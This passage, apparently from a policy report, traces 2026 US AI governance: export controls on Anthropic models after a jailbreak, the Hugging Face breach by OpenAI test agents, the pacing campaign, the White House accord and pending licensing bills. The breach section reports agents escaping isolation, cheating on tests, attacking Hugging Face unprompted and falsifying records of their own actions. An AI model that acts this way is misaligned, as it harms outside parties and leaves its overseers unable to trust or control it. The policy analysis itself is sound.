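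The controls were first eased on 26 June. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), listed them in an annex and also let their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, use the model. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed blocked, which makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about how Anthropic had restricted it.

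Lutnick lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In his letter, he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but that also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, help from its staff with the tests, and a share of its computing power.

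The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### The law behind the letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 law. The regulations mostly work through published lists of controlled goods and technology. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

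They also need less agreement inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This helps explain how the government acted faster than Arizona or California did in the self-driving car cases. It acted within three days of the launch, although nobody had been harmed.

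It is doubtful that the law covered Anthropic's service. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the fullest analysis, published by the Harvard Law Review, begins by noting that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet the letter restricted access for nearly every foreigner in the world. The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members said this power requires consultation and public notice, and asked whether the department had met those requirements.

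It is harder to say what Anthropic exported. If it had sent the model's weights to a foreign company, the answer would be fairly easy, because the weights are the technology itself. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. This rule could well cover foreign employees who handle the weights.

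Ordinary users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If a chat with Fable 5 is not a release either, the department had no power under the deemed export rule to restrict foreign users in the United States.

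The government could answer that access gives away some of the technology through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. Harvard Law Review sees no good reason to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly than the possibility of reverse engineering.

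Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another theory, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions needed to build a hacking tool. This would avoid the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that Fable's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use from abroad. Its supporters evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

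Rozenshtein nevertheless found the order's legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. They may differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the model and its answers are informational material that the government may not restrict. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may well never rule on the case.

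### Was this a release licence?

Lutnick's letter came after the release and formally left Anthropic free to serve Americans. In practice, the public could not use Fable 5 until the Commerce Department agreed. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

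OpenAI's next model is a closer match, because the government intervened before the launch. In late June the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied, although its tests had put the model below its own "critical" level for hacking, according to Fortune (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

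| Model | What the government did | Legal force | When the limits ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Required a licence for access by foreign nationals, three days after release | Criminal and civil penalties | 26 June for listed US organisations, 30 June for the rest |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | The same | The same | 30 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a launch to approved customers only | None | 9 July |
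| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | None | No known limits |

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the June order. Spencer Fane concludes that the voluntary framework had become coercive. The threat cannot fully explain why OpenAI worked with officials on the release, since that work began before Anthropic received its letter.

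For a few weeks, then, the United States had something close to a licensing requirement for releasing two companies' most capable models. It lacked most of what makes a licensing system predictable. Developers had no form to file, no deadline for an answer, no right of appeal and no published standard to meet, such as the pass mark in China's rules for public chatbots.

The framework that the June order called for did little to fill the gap. Officials discussed it on 4 August with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies, but Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies present agreed to the arrangement. Outsiders could not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were, and smaller laboratories complained about this in Fortune's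 *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Critics of licensing in 2023 feared that it would favour the largest companies. A secret threshold that only some developers have discussed with officials seems more likely to do so than a published one.

By the autumn, access to Anthropic's restricted model depended less visibly on the government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) announces that Fable is available to all users and that organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the company's own verification programmes.

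### Fast discretion or fixed rules

Supporters of the June order defended it mainly as an emergency measure. Sacks presented it as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. Kessler argued for keeping this kind of flexibility, telling the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". These arguments have some merit, since the NSA's tests did not exist yet and Congress would have needed months to pass even a simple bill.

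Others suspected that the government held a grudge. The Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic earlier in the year, in a dispute that the company was still fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. At first the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence that a grudge wasn't the only motive, but the government talked with OpenAI before its launch, whereas Anthropic faced a recall and a threat of prosecution. Without a public standard, people outside the government can't tell whether this difference reflects the models' risks or the companies' relationships with the government.

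Members of both parties criticized the method. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations later attacked the August framework for being secret and voluntary.

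Anthropic said in a statement on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It warned that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

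A scale like this would give a licensing agency a way to tell a trivial flaw from a dangerous one, which it lacked in June. The scale would not determine how severe a flaw must be before the government may act, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to set that standard. Congress had not done so by early December, although bills such as the MONITOR Act were pending, and the accord that companies signed at the White House in September was voluntary.

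### Access, not training

None of these measures limited a training run. The June letter controlled who could use two finished models, and Anthropic remained free to train larger ones. Anthropic's American employees could also have kept using Mythos 5 to help build its successor, since the letter restricted only foreign nationals. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that regulators now ask who should have access to a model, and for what purpose, more than whether it should exist.

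Export law could still hinder training indirectly, by restricting who can work on it. Leading AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and of all a model's users, the deemed export rule most clearly covers those who work with the weights. A lasting control on weights would force a company to get licences for these researchers or move them to other work. Rozenshtein warns that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix a model's safety problems, and make it harder for American companies to recruit abroad. But such a control would slow small training runs as readily as large ones, and a company with enough American staff could still train any model it wanted.

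## The Hugging Face breach, the calls to slow down and the White House accord

Three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, and no American regulator had the power to approve or forbid such tests. By the end of September, the heads of the leading developers had called for slower progress, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed or size of training runs.

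### What OpenAI's agents did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its products. The models ran as agents, with each copy working through a long task on its own. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but many got past the isolation, found each other and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Hundreds then joined an attack on Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

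The direct harm was small. The agents obtained some private data and login details and copied private test material into a public dataset. They did not improve their scores. Most already had the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, about a week after the main attack, and the company took responsibility two days later. By then the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related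 outage in early July did not realise what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Some risked failing their task to get information for the group. Agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. This matters for any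 inspection system because inspectors would rely on such records.

The investigation was narrow. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them mainly to the events of early July and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR writes that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants for a fuller inquiry, including interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data.

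The breach did delay some training. OpenAI locked away the model's weights and postponed its frontier reinforcement learning runs while it improved security. No government ordered the delay. Of the incidents since 2018 described here, this one came closest to limiting training.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide it. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.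 These disclosures made it harder to blame the Hugging Face breach on one careless firm, although OpenAI's agents, unlike Claude, had gained internet access on their own.

The breach only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, but it did little damage, and the public learned about it in stages over nearly six weeks. Gwern objected that people may see a clumsy failure as a joke instead of a warning, but OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot", and a competitor soon used it to argue for slowing down the whole industry.

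### The responses, July to December

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it asked for or decided |
|---|---|---|
| July | AI company employees publish a statement on pacing | American support for developing ways to slow AI progress |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its models attacked Hugging Face | No new rule |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish detailed reports | Stricter safeguards within OpenAI |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | A public warning about extinction |
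| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan, and three rivals respond | Evaluators inside companies, then national and global coordination |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies | A ruling that their leaders agreed illegally to slow down |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
| 3 December | The companies and the White House set deadlines | Outside auditors by 31 December |

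In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They want governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

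Senator Josh Hawley, who had supported licensing since 2023, opened an inquiry. Then, in early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He warned that AI developers sincerely believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Trent, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Members of Congress urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a compulsory pause.

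In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday, 12 September, Amodei gives faster progress as his first concern and the Hugging Face breach as his second. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast combines the agents' observed behaviour with abilities they did not yet have, and the small harm in July neither proves nor refutes it.

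His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on ways to verify compliance.

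Anthropic committed only to the first step. Embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, while the usual tests before release cover only finished models. But the plan did not specify how much progress should slow. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, so a company could support the plan and still disagree with him about almost any particular run.

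His competitors replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed ninety minutes later that the industry needed to pace the frontier. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of the three promised to delay a particular model.

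The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed 17 days later. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order signed the same day that replaces the older term in government use. The signatories were Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

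- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all this work

The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from accessing systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it allows for later laws.

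The accord also had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It agreed dates with the companies at a meeting on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company must have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board reviews also have a January date, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Since the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may start work without a common measure of whether a company's controls are good enough.

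### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Companies would find it legally harder to agree on a common pace than on common safety checks. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products could count as such a restraint. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

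Under antitrust law, a company can still slow down by itself, and companies can generally join in asking the government for a law that slows them all. They take a much greater legal risk if they agree among themselves how long to wait before the next training run. Sharing test methods or incident reports is usually safer, since it need not delay anyone's product. These differences help explain why the accord includes audits and meetings on standards but no limit on the pace of development.

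The Associated Press reported that the subscribers who sued on 18 September named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI as defendants. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The replies to Amodei look like weak evidence of an agreement, because they set no date and no limit on output. But even a failed lawsuit can be expensive and force companies to hand over internal messages, which gives their lawyers a reason to discourage further talks.

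Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides real leadership. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

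The government has other ways to reduce the legal risk. Congress could order companies to slow down, so they would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting order, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Using it to slow AI would be unusual, because the act exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence.

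### Commercial pressure and unilateral promises

Even if companies could legally slow down together, each would have reasons to keep going. If training compute continued to grow fivefold a year, a company that paused alone for six months would face competitors whose largest runs were about 2.2 times the size of its own. It might also lose customers and staff before anyone knew whether the pause had made its models safer.

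The companies had a great deal of money at stake. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, around the signing of the accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent. In a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic described how it could reach a value above $2 trillion, while warning that its technology could threaten humanity's existence. OpenAI postponed its own stock market listing, saying it needed to be able to make safety decisions with confidence, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

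Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026 it withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause, and the September plan did not restore them. Under the plan's first step, an evaluator could tell the public that Anthropic was moving too fast, but Anthropic would still decide whether to stop. In November the Center for AI Safety cited the February withdrawal when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported.

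In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a general pause, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise is much looser than the old one because it includes no test that would trigger a halt.

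On the night of the September essay, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. The challenge was fair in one respect, because antitrust law did not stop either company from acting alone. But slowing down alone would hurt a company more than slowing down alongside its rivals, so a company could refuse and still sincerely want a rule that applied to everyone.

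The companies' behaviour since then does not settle the matter. OpenAI had delayed some training before Sacks wrote, and in November Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. Anthropic also released two more capable models that month. Outsiders have no agreed measure of how fast development moves inside a company, so they cannot tell how much the delays slowed it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a frequent critic of technology executives' manifestos, questions whether Amodei or the industry should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei is worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects Amodei's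 comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors can change a bank's behaviour only with the government's power to impose serious penalties behind them, and METR cannot impose such penalties.

METR's account of its work at OpenAI supports Karpf's argument. Bank supervisors do not have to worry that a critical report will end their access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

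These evaluators cannot fine Anthropic or halt a training run. But they could make a later legal limit easier to enforce, since a regulator would need someone who knew what the company was training.

### How much did the breach cause?

Most of the ideas in Amodei's plan and the accord are older than the breach.

| Idea | Version before July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent audits | Altman's licensing proposal, May 2023 |
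| Limits on the rate of progress | OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 |
| Coordination with rival states | Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, 2023 |
| Checks on models used inside companies | California's SB 53, September 2025 |
| Government power to block a dangerous model | Amodei's policy essay, June 2026 |

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) appeared on 10 June, about a month before the attack, so the breach cannot explain why Amodei wanted stronger government powers. Anthropic also said in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause. The breach may explain why Amodei went from wanting the option of slowing down to wanting to slow down.

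Faster AI progress is the strongest rival explanation for the calls to slow down. Amodei lists it first, and the employees' statement gives it as the only reason, without mentioning the breach. If OpenAI's agents had stayed isolated, many of the same people would probably still have called for ways to slow down. But faster progress was gradual, so it does not explain why four competing executives took similar positions on the same Saturday in September.

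Coxon's resignation fits that timing better, because it came only days before the essay, whereas OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the breach 53 days earlier. But the detailed reports came out only 17 days before the essay, and Amodei relies on their findings about agents making sacrifices for the group. The investigation may have mattered as much as the attack, because it gave him evidence of behaviour the first announcements did not describe. The resignation then made the subject harder for politicians to ignore.

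The coming elections help explain the politicians' interest. The midterms were 52 days away when the executives replied to Amodei. Berkowitz suggests that supporting a slowdown might help the industry avoid a crackdown on worse terms. The White House also had a reason to show that it was acting before the vote. The elections explain much less about the employees' statement in July or Amodei's proposals in June. The export controls are another possible influence, since AI companies had just learned from them that the government could restrict their products with a letter.

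The accord's wording is the clearest sign of the breach's influence. Its provision on models accessing systems in unintended ways closely matches what happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Amodei's emphasis on inspecting the training process as well as finished models also fits an incident that began before any release. The breach probably shaped these details and made the case for slowing down more credible, but the wider campaign already had other causes. Comparing news coverage and statements in Congress week by week could test this, but the reports, the resignation and the election campaign came so close together that the comparison might not separate their effects.

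### Why the first result was voluntary

The government had no ready legal power that suited the breach. Export controls had worked against Anthropic because foreigners could use its models, but OpenAI's main model was internal, and the problem was how it behaved in a test. Under California's SB 53, the break-in would probably not have counted as a critical incident unless the agents' falsified records had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Either way, California could not have halted OpenAI's training.

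The administration did not want new powers either. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The June order had already set up a voluntary framework for testing models, so officials had a recent precedent. A law would have needed agreement in both houses of Congress shortly before an election, whereas an accord needed only Trump and six executives to agree. In Kingdon's terms, public attention had opened a policy window, but the politics favoured the proposal that required the least from the people who had to approve it.

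The accord's terms were also relatively easy for the companies to accept. Large developers already had to publish safety plans in California, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The accord brings in outside auditors sooner and applies nationwide, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". A training cap would have required the companies to give up planned models and officials to choose a number that nobody had agreed on.

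The nuclear industry also responded to Three Mile Island by setting up its own inspection body, but that body was backed by a regulator that could shut reactors. AI auditors have no such backing. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Some past voluntary measures have led to binding rules, and others have not. The nuclear guidelines of 1984 and 1985 became the basis for binding conventions within months of Chernobyl, but the testing promises that seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023 had not become federal law by December 2026.

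## The licensing and ban bills before Congress in late 2026

The White House accord creates no legal duties, but members of Congress had spent months drafting bills that would. By mid-September they had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four of the bills pending in early December would go further than any American law so far. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each let the federal government block a dangerous model. The Ban Superintelligence Act would also require developers to get permission before they train an advanced model. None had passed, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

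### From overriding state laws to adding to them

The first of these drafts was largely a bargain over state laws. On 4 June, two days after President Trump's order on frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

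In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had federal duties much like California's, including publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a new kind of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which CAISI would license and oversee. CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

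The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". LawAI, a legal research institute, liked several of the federal duties but advised Congress not to pass the draft without a narrower override of state law and stronger federal powers. DLA Piper thought the draft could override the state laws on frontier models, while the Washington Examiner reported that it would not.

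In July Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed at a single national standard. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed both versions, welcomed uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, states could have continued to regulate how companies deploy models, but not how they develop them.

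A Senate draft reported in September would also have overridden state AI laws. Its negotiators were the majority leader, John Thune; Ted Cruz, who had led the 2025 attempt at preemption; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and at least 17 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They asked for a strong federal minimum that states could add to, binding standards set by the government, and independent checks before companies deploy models internally or externally.

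In October Politico obtained a confidential draft of a narrower bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

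On the public evidence, neither the jailbreak that led to the June export controls nor the Hugging Face breach would clearly have met that standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might have made it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as sensible and said the company had been advocating them since June. Within days, however, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

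By December the leading bills no longer included the override of state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that none of the three Commerce Department bills would preempt stronger state laws, and call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Trahan's own bill had dropped the override, and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, though he and Trahan were still talking.

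The Democrats' victory in the November midterms probably helped, because it reduced the need to offer an override of state laws in exchange for Republican votes. But the coalition had already asked for the same thing in September, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a broad override in 2025. By autumn there were also more state laws to defend, including Illinois's audit requirement.

### The main bills compared

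The Senate column describes the draft as it stood in September. The SAFE AI Act is also still a draft. A dash marks a point that the cited summaries leave open.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Ban Superintelligence Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Work on frontier models | Advanced models | Training above 10^26 FLOP in the July version, with more duties for bigger firms | Work on AI that a new department defines as "advanced" | Having the most advanced capabilities |
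| What it covers | Development, internal use and release | Release | Release, plus reports on internal use in the July version | Training, use and release | Product design and release |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | The new department | Disputed among negotiators |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government | The new department | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |
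| Penalties | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | – | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version | Up to 20 years in prison, closure of companies, 10-year industry bans | – |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | – | – | A pause until the department has opened and written its rules | – |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | – | Overridden |

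### Verifiers and release licences

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three Commerce Department bills. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers in the July version. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, perhaps five companies, would need a licensed verifier to assess them continuously.

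The tiers combine a compute threshold with a spending test that would cover a company's experiments and internal models. They are lenient on smaller competitors. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in about a year, which would come to only about $650 million over three years, so a similar firm would probably fall below the middle tier unless its other development costs were large.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would assess whether a company's framework, if followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. This is a harder job than that of an Illinois auditor, who checks whether a company keeps its promises. King prefers such assessments to writing technical standards into law because methods can improve without a new act of Congress. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed on the Obernolte–Trahan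 bill, adds that verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

Trahan's revision gives the government power to block a dangerous model but still contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. Verifiers might therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a developer would have reason to choose a lenient verifier.

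*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives the July bill's maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. The penalty would grow if a developer delayed, unlike California's fine of $1 million per violation. Even so, $1 million is about 1 percent of what Anthropic spent each day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, though officials denied that it needed their permission. A licensing law would at least settle whether permission was required.

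Private verifiers would do the testing under the MONITOR Act too. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them. Schiff's main argument was that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

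An older bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a federal testing programme. The Department of Energy would have to set up the programme within 90 days, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

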